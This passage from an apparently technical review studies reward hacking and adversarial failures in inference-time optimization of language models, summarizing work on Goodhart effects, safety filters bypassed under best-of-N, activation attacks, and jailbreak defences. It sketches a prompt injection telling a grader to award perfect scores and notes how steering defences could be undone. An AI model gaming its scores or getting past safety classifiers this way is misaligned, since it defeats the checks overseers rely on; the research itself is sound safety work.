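The mediocre answer scores 0.14 below the good one, so its odds relative to the good answer shrink by a factor of exp(0.14b), which is 4 at b = 10 and about 1,100 at b = 50. The bad answer scores 0.02 above the good one, so its odds grow by only exp(0.02b), which is 2.7 at b = 50 and 55 at b = 200. Expected quality therefore rises while the optimizer is mostly making the mediocre answer less likely. It peaks at 0.86 near b = 28, then falls toward 0.4 as the bad answer displaces the good one. The expected score rises throughout, so it doesn't reveal the decline in quality.

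In general, expected quality changes with b at a rate equal to the covariance of quality and score under the current probabilities. More optimization helps as long as, among the answers that still have appreciable probability, the higher-scoring ones are also better. By b = 50, only two such answers remain, and the worse one has the higher score.

Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, treats reinforcement learning from human feedback as this kind of exponential reweighting. Gans argues that the reweighting improves quality when the learned reward is well specified and the objective is stable, but can amplify the error when the reward departs from true quality.

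### Four ways for score and goal to come apart

*Embedded Agency* follows Manheim and Garrabrant, who in 2018 distinguished four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

Regressional Goodhart needs only a noisy score. If the score is the true quality plus a random error, the highest-scoring answers will tend to be those whose errors raise their scores. LatentSeek stops at the first draft whose score passes a threshold, so its output includes disproportionately many drafts that the model scored too generously. This alone is usually harmless, since the chosen draft can still be better than average even though it is worse than its score suggests. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* finds only a weak effect when the errors follow a normal distribution. When very large errors are common enough (a power law with a thicker tail than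 that of the true quality), score and true quality are negatively correlated among the top scores.

In extremal Goodhart, optimization moves outside the range in which the score and the goal are correlated. In *Pref-CTRL*, for example, a small network scores a hidden state and the software edits that state to raise the score. If the network was trained on hidden states from ordinary text, its score may not reflect quality once the edits have moved the state far enough from those. This fault can overlap with the problem of off-distribution activations, because the edited state may be unlike those that both the scoring network and the layers that write the answer were trained on. The two faults are still separate, because a scoring network can misjudge a state that the language model handles well.

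Causal Goodhart arises when score and quality are correlated only because a third factor causes both. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. Informative answers tend to be both long and good, so a reward model may learn to favour length, and selecting for its score then yields longer answers that are no better. The same problem can arise when confidence is the score. Working out an answer usually makes a model confident, but Tent raises confidence directly, which does not make the model work anything out.

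In adversarial Goodhart, an agent games the measure for its own ends. With LatentSeek, a web page's owner could plant text telling the model to give any draft a perfect grade, and a user could then paste that page into a question. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* treats the model itself as the agent, and did not expect models of that time to be capable of such manipulation. Gradient ascent has no ends of its own, but it can find what a manipulator would look for, an input that scores far better than it should. Researchers construct adversarial perturbations with the same kind of search, so adversarial Goodhart overlaps with the adversarial-perturbation diagnosis. The overlap is again partial, because a small perturbation can also disrupt the network that writes the answer when the score is perfectly accurate.

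### LTPO: raising a model's confidence

Ye and colleagues, who developed Latent Thought Policy Optimization (LTPO), reported the best-documented failure of a score in per-input optimization. LTPO puts between 2 and 10 placeholder tokens in the prompt, depending on the task. The prompt describes them as special tokens that may hold useful compressed reasoning and that the model can ignore if they don't help. They hold no reasoning at first. LTPO then adjusts their embeddings, which Ye and colleagues call latent thought vectors. H denotes the full set of these vectors.

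In each round, the software adds random noise ε, with standard deviation σ, to every number in H and runs the model once over the prompt and the noisy vectors, without writing any text. The reward R is the model's confidence about the next token, averaged over the placeholders and usually computed from the 10 most probable tokens at each. The update is

H ← H + η R(H + ε) ε / σ²

so noise that earned a high reward pulls H further in its direction than noise that earned a low one. The noise usually shrinks by 5% or 10% per round, and most settings use 20 rounds. The software then takes the vectors that earned the highest reward at any point, and the model writes its answer once. Ye and colleagues found that these vectors consistently gave better accuracy than those from the last round.

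With the published settings, the update barely changes H. For Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K, σ starts at 10 and η is 0.01. If the reward is about 5, the first update moves a typical number in H by about 0.005, whereas the noise has just moved it by about 10. Because LTPO scores the noisy vectors and keeps the best ones, it works much like drawing 20 random perturbations and choosing the one with the highest confidence.

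The table gives average accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks, in percent. The middle column uses LTPO's prompt and placeholders without optimizing them.

| Model | Step-by-step prompting | Placeholders, not optimized | LTPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42.4 | 45.9 | 48.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 41.5 | 42.6 | 46.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 54.5 | 54.4 | 56.8 |
| Qwen3 14B | 54.6 | 52.7 | 55.9 |

LTPO has the best average for every model, beating the unoptimized placeholders by 2.4 to 3.8 points. However, two of the five benchmarks are AIME papers with 30 problems each, and each paper counts as much toward the average as GSM8K with its 1,319 problems. For Llama 3.1 8B, three additional AIME problems account for 2.0 of the 2.7 points gained. Ye and colleagues also chose the settings separately for each model and benchmark. When they ran Llama 3.1 8B with one fixed configuration, LTPO did slightly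 worse than the unoptimized placeholders on all three larger benchmarks and solved one more problem on each AIME paper.

LTPO did better in other tests. When Qwen3 14B could write up to 64,000 tokens, it solved 48 of the 60 AIME problems with LTPO and 45 without. On a test of reasoning about dates, Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy rose from 64.4% to 76.4% with LTPO, although that test had no comparison with unoptimized placeholders. LTPO also shortened Llama 3.1 8B's AIME 2024 solutions from an average of 2,886 tokens to 1,420, which saved far more time than the optimization took.

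In the failure case, the problem is to find the smallest positive multiple of 30 whose digits are all 0 or 2. The correct answer is 2220, but LTPO returned 120, which contains a 1. The solution gets to 222, includes a false statement about multiplying it by 2, and ends with the false statement that 30 × 4 = 120 has only the digits 0 and 2. The vectors that led to 120 had a reward of 6.375, higher than the 4.781 for the vectors that led to 2220.

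Ye and colleagues conclude that the optimization can overfit to the model's internal confidence. In their analysis, each vector has a level of confidence, which the software can measure, and a level of correctness, which it can't. A small step that raises confidence also raises correctness only if the two slopes broadly agree, which is the condition Hu and colleagues had checked for their own method. Ye and colleagues prove that a search starting on the slopes leading up to a confidence peak will end at that peak, even if correctness there is low. This is true almost by definition, and it doesn't show how common peaks with low correctness are. The proof also assumes many small steps, which is a poor description of an algorithm whose noise is much larger than its updates.

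I don't think "overconfidence in a wrong answer" quite describes what happened, though.

The software measures confidence before the model starts writing the solution, so 6.375 is not the model's confidence in 120. At most placeholders, the next token in the prompt is another placeholder, and confidence in that prediction has no obvious connection to multiples of 30. The score does seem to carry some information, because the highest-reward vectors do better on average than the last ones. But a single example can't show how often the score is misleading. Ye and colleagues also don't report what the model answered without optimization, so the search may not have made this answer any worse.

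A score based on agreement among a model's own answers has a similar weakness. *Self-Induced Outcome Potential* (2026), a paper on training AI agents without an external checker, warns that such a score can reward an answer merely because many attempts reach it, though the model may be repeating the same bias each time.

### When more search makes the answer worse

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* made the rise-and-fall curve well known by optimizing against small reward models that imitated a larger "gold" one. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) try to explain when the curve appears in methods that choose among a model's answers without changing the model. They compare best-of-N to an auction in which the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value. As the software samples more answers, it becomes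 more likely that the top-scoring one won because of an error in the score.

Their theorem concerns a setting θ that controls how hard a method optimizes, such as N in best-of-N. Rank all the answers by proxy score and let u be an answer's position, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. The theorem has two main conditions:

- Raising θ must shift probability toward higher scores in an orderly way, so that the ratio of new to old probability increases with u.
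- The rate at which log-probability changes with θ must also increase with u.

Best-of-N meets both conditions, since the winner's position has density N·u^(N−1). The theorem then implies that, for any bounded measure of true quality, expected quality either moves in one direction as θ grows or reverses direction exactly once.

So quality can only rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall (reward hacking), or fall and then rise, which Khalaf and colleagues call reward grokking. For smooth quality curves, the outcome depends on the two ends of the ranking. Hacking occurs when quality rises with score near the bottom and falls with score near the top.

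The theorem is too broad as stated. Suppose the bottom half of the ranking has quality 0, the next 40% has quality 1, the next 9% has quality 0, and the top 1% has quality 1. Expected quality under best-of-N is then

1 + 0.9^N − 0.5^N − 0.99^N

which is 0.41 for one sample, 0.63 for three, 0.29 for 25 and 0.95 for 300. It turns twice. The proof goes wrong by applying a result about a fixed function to one that changes with θ. A single turn does follow if quality changes direction at most once along the ranking, as in the three-answer example, where it goes from 0.6 up to 0.9 and down to 0.4. Real reward models may often satisfy this, but a developer would have to check.

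As a remedy, Khalaf and colleagues propose HedgeTune, which finds the turning point and stops optimizing there. It needs a sample of answers with both proxy scores and true quality ratings, and the ratings might come from a slower, better judge. It uses this sample to estimate how quality varies with proxy-score rank, then solves for the setting at which slightly more optimization would neither help nor hurt. For a softer version of best-of-N, which picks answers at random with a preference for high scores, this is the setting at which the covariance of quality and rank reaches zero. If quality changes direction more than once, the solver could return a low point instead of a peak.

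Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 responses to a single prompt and made the score wrong only for the top-scoring ones. Even with errors confined to the top 5%, tuning the softer method improved true reward by about 10% over ordinary best-of-N from about 50 samples onward. They also ran a more realistic test with 800 prompts and 12,600 responses to each, though the "true" reward in this test was itself a reward model. For the scores, they trained small reward models on preferences from a larger one, in some runs with a quarter of the labels wrong. Tuning found the setting where true reward peaked when hacking appeared, but if the score conflicted with quality from the start, the best setting was not to optimize.

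LTPO is similar enough to best-of-20 that a developer could try HedgeTune on it, treating the number of noisy perturbations as N and using problems with known answers for the ratings. Nobody has reported doing so. HedgeTune would find the one setting that works best on average, so a developer could not have used it to identify the question about multiples of 30 as a bad one to optimize.

### Safety filters and the answers that slip through

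Constrained best-of-N tries to avoid unsafe answers by filtering them out before ranking the rest. The software samples N answers, discards those that a safety classifier rejects, and returns the remaining answer with the highest reward. In *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026) show how the ranking can defeat the filter by selecting an unsafe answer that the classifier failed to reject. They call this safety hacking.

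The filter accepts a few unsafe answers by mistake, and their effect depends on how the reward model scores them. If unsafe answers are overrepresented among the highest rewards, a larger N makes it more likely that one of them is returned. Suppose 1% of all samples are unsafe, pass the filter, and outscore every safe answer. The chance of returning an unsafe answer is then at least 63% with 100 samples and 99% with 500. In a simulation where 1% of answers were unsafe but accepted, and the reward model's errors on them were five times as large as on safe ones, the rate of safety hacking rose from 2.3% with one sample to 99.96% with 8,192. When the answer was chosen at random from the accepted ones instead, the rate stayed near 2.3%.

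The effect was much smaller with real models. Wachi and colleagues sampled 256 responses from Qwen2.5-7B to each of 714 harmful prompts, filtered them with Llama Guard 3, ranked them with the Beaver reward model, and used a separate classifier to judge safety. The share of returned responses that were unsafe rose from 9.1% with one sample to 13.4% with 256. Only 1.6 points of that 13.4% came from cases where every response that passed the filter was unsafe. In the rest, a safe response had also passed, but an unsafe one outscored it.

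Wachi and colleagues limit their theory to independent samples. They suspect, but have not shown, that methods which steer generation toward high scores could amplify the filter's mistakes more strongly. The suspicion is reasonable because in constrained best-of-N, an unsafe answer gets past the filter by chance, whereas Saglam and Kalogerias adjust a prompt's embeddings until a safety classifier gives the reply a low harm rating. This search favors replies that the classifier rates as harmless, whether or not the rating is correct.

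### What changes when the optimizer can move activations

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) compares three routes to reward hacking: training a model's weights, selecting among its answers, and rewriting its prompt. Wahi argues that a route's flexibility alone does not determine how dangerous it is.

Part of the argument is a bound on how much optimization can change the score's average error. If the error always lies within a range of width M, and the optimized system is at KL divergence d from the original, the average error can change by at most M√(d/2). When score and quality are both between 0 and 1, M is at most 2, so a divergence of 0.02 limits the change to 0.2. Best-of-20 can reach a divergence of about 2, which raises the limit to about 2, the full width of the range, so the bound no longer restricts the change.

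The bound only gives a ceiling, so a system that moves further from the original does not necessarily do worse. In Wahi's counterexample, three answers are equally likely and all worthless, but the score overrates one of them. A system that moves far from the original, toward the other two answers, has a smaller average error than before. Another system moves only about a twentieth as far, but toward the overrated answer, and its average error is larger than before.

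A second illustration replaces language models with five answers and exact calculations. When the score overrated two rare, poor answers, selection pushed true quality down to about 0.10, while a restricted method representing prompt changes ended at 0.60. When the score overrated a common, worthless answer, the restricted method fell from 0.31 to 0.04. Restricting the method therefore gives little protection when the overrated answer is already common. Wahi also cites a production system in which a revised prompt adopted vocabulary the judge favoured. The share of the system's explanations that passed the judge rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system's precision in identifying defects did not change.

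Wahi's comparison does not cover activations, but it suggests asking how far optimizing them can move a model's output from what it would normally write. Selecting the best of N samples can return only text the model wrote unaided, which limits the divergence from its normal output distribution to log N − (N−1)/N. Optimizing activations has no such built-in limit. LatentSeek's models would hardly ever produce its garbled openings unaided, so the score can be applied to answers that would not appear in any reasonable number of samples. Gradients also make the search more efficient than sampling because they indicate which changes raise the score.

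The biggest difference arises when the score is computed directly from activations. Best-of-N can only score an answer that already exists, and a person can read that answer. LTPO's reward and Pref-CTRL's value can both rise before any new text is generated, and perhaps without changing the eventual answer. A reviewer can also read a revised prompt and spot words that the judge scores highly, but can't spot an exploit by reading a revised list of 4,096 numbers. However, resetting the activations after each input keeps an exploit from spreading, whereas a shortcut in a shared prompt or a model's weights affects every later user.

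### Would a better score solve the problem?

There is good evidence that improving a flawed score works. LatentSeek became much more accurate when an exact checker replaced the model's own grades. Wachi and colleagues replaced the Beaver reward model with Skywork while keeping the same responses, filter and safety labels. As N grew to 256, safety hacking fell from 9.1% to 6.8% with Skywork, whereas it had risen to 13.4% with Beaver. The score doesn't have to be perfect. Wahi points out that a score that overrates every answer by the same amount still ranks them all correctly, so selection cannot exploit it.

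It is hard to know which improvement to the score matters. In the three-answer example, lowering the bad answer's score from 0.64 to 0.61 removes the decline completely, and quality approaches 0.9 however hard the software optimizes. Yet this correction would barely show up in a standard accuracy test, because it reduces the score's mean squared error on ordinary answers by less than 1%. Correcting the mediocre answer's score from 0.48 to its true quality of 0.60 reduces the error by 15%, but at b = 50 it lowers expected quality from 0.85 to 0.79, because the score no longer separates the mediocre answer as clearly from the good one.

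Wachi and colleagues prove a stronger version of this. They construct cases where a fraction ε of answers is unsafe but accepted, and the average errors of both the filter and the reward model shrink toward zero along with ε. About 3/ε samples are still enough to return an unsafe answer 95% of the time. If one answer in a thousand is unsafe but accepted, that is about 3,000 samples. A filter that accepts a tenth as many unsafe answers would allow ten times as many samples before the same risk of failure, which is valuable but doesn't rule the failure out.

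Scores designed to reward honesty can also fail. A Brier score penalizes the squared gap between a stated confidence and the outcome, so in principle a model scores best by reporting its true confidence. But *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) documents reward hacking under a Brier-type reward in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model at the end of its training. That training updated the model's weights over 500 steps, so the result shows that the score can be exploited, but not that a few steps of activation optimization on one input would exploit it.

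Another option is to replace raw confidence with a learned score for the internal states. *Latent Thinking Optimization* (2025) trains a reward model on a language model's latent thoughts and reports that the reward model generalizes across subjects and takes less than 0.02 seconds per sample. Its score could well be a better guide than LTPO's confidence. But the reward model is still a learned network, and an optimizer that edits latent thoughts would be editing that network's input, so it could exploit the network's errors.

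Exact checkers, where they exist, prevent most of this exploitation, but they check only what someone has specified. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes every score as a compression of what people want, which gives the same value to answers that differ in ways people care about. For example, a checker that looks only at the final answer scores a valid proof and a fabricated argument the same if both reach that answer. Goals such as harmlessness have no exact checker, so developers need to know how far they can optimize an imperfect score before it stops being a reliable measure of quality. Counting how many random samples a score can reliably rank doesn't settle this for a method that follows gradients, because such a method can reach rare scoring errors without waiting for them to turn up by chance. Developers would have to measure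 the quality of the optimizer's own answers independently of the score.

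## The case that its failures are adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input with a small change that makes a neural network get it badly wrong. The best-known ones are photographs that look unchanged to a person but that an image classifier labels as something else. Researchers find these changes by computing the gradient of the network's output with respect to the input and moving the input along it. Per-input optimization does the same thing to activations instead of pixels. On this view, its failures don't need an attacker, because a developer who raises a score by gradient ascent is using the same method an attacker would.

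Adversarial perturbations and flawed scores need different fixes. If the score is wrong about certain answers, the developer should make it more accurate. But if tiny coordinated changes to the activations have outsized effects, the optimizer can move in a bad direction even when the score is accurate on every answer anyone tests. The developer then has to make the network less sensitive to such changes.

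### Why a gradient step is so much stronger than a random one

Suppose a score is a linear function of an activation h with 4,096 numbers, S(h) = w · h. A step of length r along the gradient w raises the score by r‖w‖. A step of the same length in a random direction changes it by r‖w‖ cos θ, where θ is the angle between the step and w. In 4,096 dimensions, nearly all directions are almost perpendicular to w, and the typical size of cos θ is 1/√4,096, or 1/64. A typical random step therefore changes the score by 1/64 as much as the gradient step does, and half of random steps lower it.

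The gradient step raises the score far more than a random step of the same size because its thousands of small changes all raise the score. Suppose every entry of w is 1 or −1, and every number in h changes by 0.05. If each change has the sign that raises the score, the total gain is 4,096 × 0.05, or about 205. With random signs, the changes mostly cancel, and the total is typically about 3. If the numbers in ordinary activations are around 1 or −1 and vary independently, the score has a standard deviation of about 64 across activations. Changing each number by 5% can then give an activation with an average score a higher score than 99.9% of ordinary activations.

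It would take more than ten billion random steps to find one that gains even a tenth as much as the gradient step. LTPO, the method that returned 120 instead of 2220, works mostly by keeping the best of 20 random perturbations. On a linear score, the best of 20 would gain about 3% as much as a gradient step of the same length, so there is little geometric reason to call LTPO's wrong answer an adversarial example.

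For a small enough step, the 64-fold ratio holds for any smooth score, because every smooth function is nearly linear at short range. The length of that range depends on the network. In *Diffusion Classifier Guidance for Non-robust Classifiers*, Vaeth, Kumar and colleagues (2025) studied classifiers that decide whether a photographed face is female. They made two almost identical versions of a photograph by adding the same noise at slightly different strengths, then compared the classifier's gradients on them. The gradients changed much more sharply in a classifier trained only on clean photographs than in one trained on noisy ones. When gradients change this sharply, each one stays accurate only over a short distance, so one long step gains less than the linear formula predicts. Optimizers therefore take many short steps and recompute the gradient each time.

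### How much text a few activations can control

Fort (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations and Tokens*, measured how far this kind of search can push a language model. Fort gave a context of random tokens to eight small models, with 33 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and added a perturbation to the vectors of the first few tokens, just after the embedding layer. Fort then chose a random target text and optimized the perturbation for 300 gradient steps to make the model continue with exactly that text.

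In one demonstration, the prompt contained the sum "1 + 2 =". Changing 25 of the 1,024 numbers in the vector for the prompt's first word, "A", made the model answer "turtle". Changing all 1,024 made it recite part of a war poem.

The main result is a linear law,

tokens controlled = κ × activation positions controlled

where "controlled" means that half of the target tokens come out right. With the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, an attack on one position controlled 124 tokens, an attack on two controlled 262, and an attack on eight controlled 910. Because of the 50% threshold, a passage with no errors at all would have to be shorter than these figures suggest.

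Fort also calculated that the attacker needs about 16 bits of activations for each bit of output. Each position in this Pythia model holds 2,048 activations of 16 bits each, or 32,768 bits. Picking one token from a vocabulary of about 50,000 takes 15.6 bits, so Fort's overall estimate of 128 tokens per position comes to about 2,000 bits of output.

| Model | Numbers per position | Tokens controlled per position (κ) | Input bits per output bit |
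|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories 33M | 768 | 27 | 29 |
| Pythia 70M | 512 | 24 | 22 |
| Pythia 160M | 768 | 36 | 22 |
| Pythia 410M | 1,024 | 70 | 15 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 2,048 | 128 | 16 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 2,560 | 105 | 25 |
| Phi-1 | 2,048 | 43 | 49 |
| Phi-1.5 | 2,048 | 78 | 27 |

Fort describes the last column as remarkably stable, at roughly 16 to 25 bits. That range fits the Pythia family, but Phi-1 requires two to three times as many bits. Fort argues that attacks succeed because the attacker controls many more dimensions than the output has. If so, κ should grow with the length of the activation vector. It mostly does, though the largest Pythia model has a lower κ than the next largest.

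The law implies that an optimizer that can freely change activations can make the model produce almost any answer. At the 1.4B model's rate, the ten positions in LTPO's largest setting could determine more than a thousand tokens, which is longer than many complete solutions. If the score overrates a bad answer, the network's structure will not prevent the optimizer from finding it.

The law also suggests why per-input optimization can go wrong more easily than a steering vector. Fort found that a perturbation controlled fewer tokens in each context when it had to work in several at once. Perturbing one position controlled 124 tokens in a single context, 71 in each of two, and 17 in each of eight. A steering vector has to work on every input, so it has very little control over any particular answer, whereas a vector fitted to one question can use all of its capacity on that answer.

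But Fort chose the target text and wrote it into the loss token by token. A confidence score or a reward model gives no such target, and an optimizer maximizing one of those scores won't necessarily reach a bad answer just because one is reachable. Most of the methods in earlier sections also take far fewer than 300 steps. The experiments also didn't show that small changes are enough. *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations* (Fort, 2023), an earlier version of the study, listed perturbations of limited size as future work. (The same list mentions that attacks beyond the first layer worked equally well.) The results are therefore better evidence of how much control activations give than of adversarial perturbations in the strict sense, which requires the changes to be small.

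Fort compared activation attacks with attacks that replace input tokens. In the 70M model, forcing one chosen output token took about 8 replaced input tokens, so each replaced token controlled 0.12 output tokens. An activation position controlled about 200 times as many. Replacing tokens was more efficient per bit, needing 8 bits of input per bit of output, while activation attacks needed 22. Activation attacks are stronger because an activation vector has many more bits to change than a token does.

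LatentSeek and ∇-Reasoner pass on only tokens, so they give the optimizer much less control per position than GradCuit or Plug and Play, which pass on vectors. Pref-CTRL matches the setting of the 64-fold example because its optimizer edits the scoring network's own input.

### What happened in image generators

Researchers have studied this problem longest in image generation. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in small steps until an image appears. In 2021 Dhariwal and Nichol popularized classifier guidance, which also moves the image at each step along the gradient of log p(y | x), a classifier's log-probability that image x belongs to the requested class y. This has the same structure as Plug and Play. The diffusion model keeps the image realistic while the classifier moves it toward the requested class.

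The classifier in the original method has to be trained on noisy images because its inputs are noisy. A variant called training-free guidance avoids this step by using any classifier already trained on clean images. At each step, the software estimates what the finished image will look like and gives that estimate to the classifier.

Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Improving Training-free Loss-based Diffusion Guidance*, proved a result about why the cheaper variant is more sensitive to adversarial gradients. Take a loss whose size never exceeds C, and average it over random noise of standard deviation σ added to the input. The averaged loss can change by at most

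C √(2/π) / σ

per unit of distance, or about 0.8 C/σ. With σ = 1, moving the input by 0.01 can change the averaged loss by at most 0.8% of C. A classifier that has trained on noisy images behaves roughly like such an average, so no tiny change can swing it very far. A classifier that has seen only clean images has no such limit. The proof compares guarantees, so it doesn't show that every clean-image classifier is in fact worse. The guarantee also weakens toward the end of generation, when there is little noise left and σ is small.

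Shen and colleagues then examined the classifiers' gradients without the diffusion model. Starting from random backgrounds, they took 1,000 gradient steps toward classes such as "goldfinch". The results were recognizable as the target class with the noise-trained classifier, but not with a standard classifier trained on clean images.

Another reported failure closely matches this section's claim. The software was guiding a diffusion model toward an image of an indigo bird. The guidance failed, yet the classifier's loss fell to a low level. Nobody was attacking the system, and a developer watching only the loss would have thought the run had gone well. A flawed score also explains this failure, since the classifier was wrong about the final image. But if the failure is adversarial, smoothing the classifier should help even if it doesn't become more accurate.

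Shen and colleagues tested a remedy of this kind. At each step they shifted, resized, recoloured or partly covered the estimated image in several random ways, and averaged the gradients. With ten variations, the colour and shape of the target began to appear in the standard classifier's gradients. On a benchmark of text prompts, their method matched the prompts better than four rivals, scoring 27.7 against the best rival's 25.9. They used one network to guide the images and a larger one to grade them, so that images that fooled only the guide would not score well. But their method also changed the step size, so the averaging may not account for all of the gain. They concluded that nobody can eliminate adversarial gradients completely without extra training.

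Saglam and Kalogerias's safety method also smooths in a similar way, because its noisy trials give, on average, the gradient of a harm rating averaged over the noise. The bound above applies to that averaged rating, which might help explain why they could not run the method backwards.

### Classifiers trained to resist attacks

A more direct test is to keep the diffusion model and replace the classifier with one that is harder to fool. Kawar, Ganz and Elad (2022) did this with adversarial training in *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance*. They attacked each noisy training image with up to seven gradient steps, stopping as soon as the classifier mislabeled it, and trained the classifier to label the attacked image correctly. The table compares 50,000 generated images from each setup. FID measures how far generated images are from real ones, so lower is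 better. Precision reflects realism and recall reflects variety.

| Measure | No guidance | Ordinary classifier | Robust classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| FID | 5.91 | 2.97 | 2.85 |
| Precision | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Recall | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.56 |

Kawar and colleagues also showed people 200 pairs of images, one from each classifier, made from the same starting noise. More raters preferred the robust classifier's image in 61.5% of the pairs and the ordinary classifier's in 31.5%.

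So robustness helps, as the adversarial view predicts. But the ordinary classifier had already delivered 96% of the improvement in FID, which is hard to square with the idea that its gradients were mostly adversarial. This evidence against the adversarial view is weaker than it looks, partly because the ordinary classifier had trained on noisy images and so was already smoother than a standard one. FID also relies on the internal features of another neural network, so guidance might improve the score partly by fooling that network, a possibility Kawar and colleagues raise, citing earlier work. The survey avoids this problem, but it did not include unguided images, so it can't show how much the ordinary classifier improved the images in people's judgment.

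### Sparse autoencoders under attack

If adversarial changes work by spreading tiny adjustments over thousands of numbers, a developer might filter them out by replacing each activation with an approximation built from a few components. A sparse autoencoder can do this. It converts an activation h into a list z, typically 16 times as long, in which nearly all entries are zero. It then rebuilds an approximation of h from the few nonzero entries. Each entry of z is a feature, and many features correspond to something a person can name. However, an attacker can manipulate features too, by making small changes to the input.

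In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders*, Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal (2026) inserted a sparse autoencoder at a middle layer of six models, so that later layers received its reconstruction of the activation instead of the original. They then tested the models with GCG, an attack that uses gradients to search for 20 tokens that make a model comply when added to a harmful request. Inserting the autoencoder lowered the median attack success rate from 55.0% to 19.05%, even though the attacker could compute gradients through it. For BEAST, an attack that searches without gradients, the median fell from 19.35% to 9.7%.

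The results for each model are more complicated. The table shows the percentage of about 218 harmful requests that each model fulfilled, with GCG optimized separately against each version.

| Model | Plain request, original | Plain request, with autoencoder | GCG, original | GCG, with autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 13.8 | 8.3 | 53.2 | 23.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 29.6 | 1.8 | 77.3 | 38.1 |
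| Gemma 2 27B | 52.8 | 33.5 | 74.8 | 41.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.8 | 26.1 | 49.5 | 14.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 21.6 | 10.1 | 43.1 | 5.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 48.6 | 16.1 | 53.2 | 16.1 |

In five of the six models, the autoencoder reduced compliance even without an attack, so some of the protection comes from a general change in the model's behavior rather than from resisting gradients. The sixth, Llama 3.1 8B, fulfilled more plain requests than before. With the autoencoder in place, GCG did no better than a plain request on Mistral and worse than one on both Llama models, so the search failed outright on those three.

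The changes in the gradients fit this. In Llama 3.1 8B, the cosine similarity between successive gradients rose from 0.50 to 0.80, and the attack's loss stayed about 31% higher. Saiyed and colleagues interpret this as a stalled search, because the autoencoder leaves fewer directions to try. But running the search for longer may be enough to overcome this. When they extended the attack from 500 to 1,500 steps, the token strings it found through Llama's autoencoder fooled the original model 64% of the time, up from 24%.

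Stronger compression gave more protection but had drawbacks. Saiyed and colleagues took attacks that GCG had found on the original Gemma 2 9B and tried them on versions with different autoencoders. The attacks succeeded 77.3% of the time on the original model, 21.2% with 310 active features per token, and 0.9% with about 11. An autoencoder at layer 5 also cut success to 0.9%, while one at layer 35 left it at 51.4%. Inserting the autoencoder very early had side effects on how the model responded to plain requests.

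### Steering features to block jailbreaks

*Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (Assogba, Cortellazzi et al., 2026) uses features more selectively. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training, often by wrapping a harmful request in a role-play or a template. The method compares the features on a request's words with and without such a wrapper. It selects the features that shift consistently and shifts them back when the model is in use. In Llama 3.1 8B, the wrappers weakened all 25 top-ranked features, which suggests that jailbreaks work partly by suppressing information the model would normally represent about a request.

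The table shows safety scores on twelve kinds of jailbreak, where 100 means no harmful replies. Both steering columns use the safest setting that lowers knowledge, instruction-following and fluency by no more than 10 points each. The reminder is a few sentences in the prompt telling the model to be responsible. The filter is OpenAI's moderation classifier, applied to the prompt.

| Model | No defence | Feature steering | Ordinary steering | Reminder | Filter |
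|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 53.9 | 63.3 | 60.4 | 60.1 | 82.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 56.2 | 70.5 | 70.1 | 63.8 | 84.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.5 | 74.1 | 67.4 | 77.3 | 82.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 53.3 | 70.4 | 57.3 | 64.1 | 78.9 |

Feature steering raised safety by 6.5 to 17.1 points and beat ordinary steering on all four models, though only barely on Gemma 2 9B. But the simple reminder did better than feature steering on Llama, and the filter did better on all four models. The comparison favors the filter because it assumes the filter never blocks a harmless prompt and so leaves the undefended model's usefulness unchanged. Feature steering can reach a safety score of about 99, but fluency then falls to 20 out of 100 on the smaller Gemma and to 6 or less on the other three models.

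PAIR is an attack in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request based on the target's replies. The undefended models scored only 17 to 22 against it. Feature steering raised their scores to between 25 and 36 under the same 10-point limit. When Assogba and colleagues allowed a 25-point loss, three of the models reached 63 to 68 and Gemma 2 9B reached 34.

A per-input optimizer with access to activations is in a stronger position than the text attacks these defences face. An inserted autoencoder can't filter a change that the optimizer makes in a later layer. Feature steering is weaker still. Assogba and colleagues show that, for fixed settings, it amounts to adding the same vector v to every activation, so an optimizer that can adjust activations at that layer only has to find −v to undo it. A later section discusses whether limits on the search space would work better.

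### If the gradients are adversarial, why do answers improve?

The obvious objection is that LatentSeek and ∇-Reasoner solve more problems than the same models do unaided, which would not happen if the gradient led only to adversarial noise. Hu and colleagues found that a first step on their score rarely pointed away from the right answer. Image classifiers provide similar evidence, including those not trained on noise.

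Vaeth and colleagues tried to guide a diffusion model with their ordinary classifier, which had seen only clean photographs. Used directly, it pushed the images so far off course that the process produced nothing usable. They then applied the classifier to an estimate of the finished image and replaced each gradient g with a running average,

ν ← 0.99 ν + 0.01 g

which keeps the part of the gradient that stays the same from step to step and cancels much of the part that keeps changing. With these two changes, the ordinary classifier gave images closer to real photographs of the requested class than the noise-trained classifier did. The useful information had been in its gradients all along.

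Proponents of this view reply that the same gradient can be both useful and adversarial. Kawar and colleagues repeat a proof from earlier work that someone could change a classifier's gradients arbitrarily without affecting its accuracy or training loss. A developer can therefore learn very little about the gradient from a high test score.

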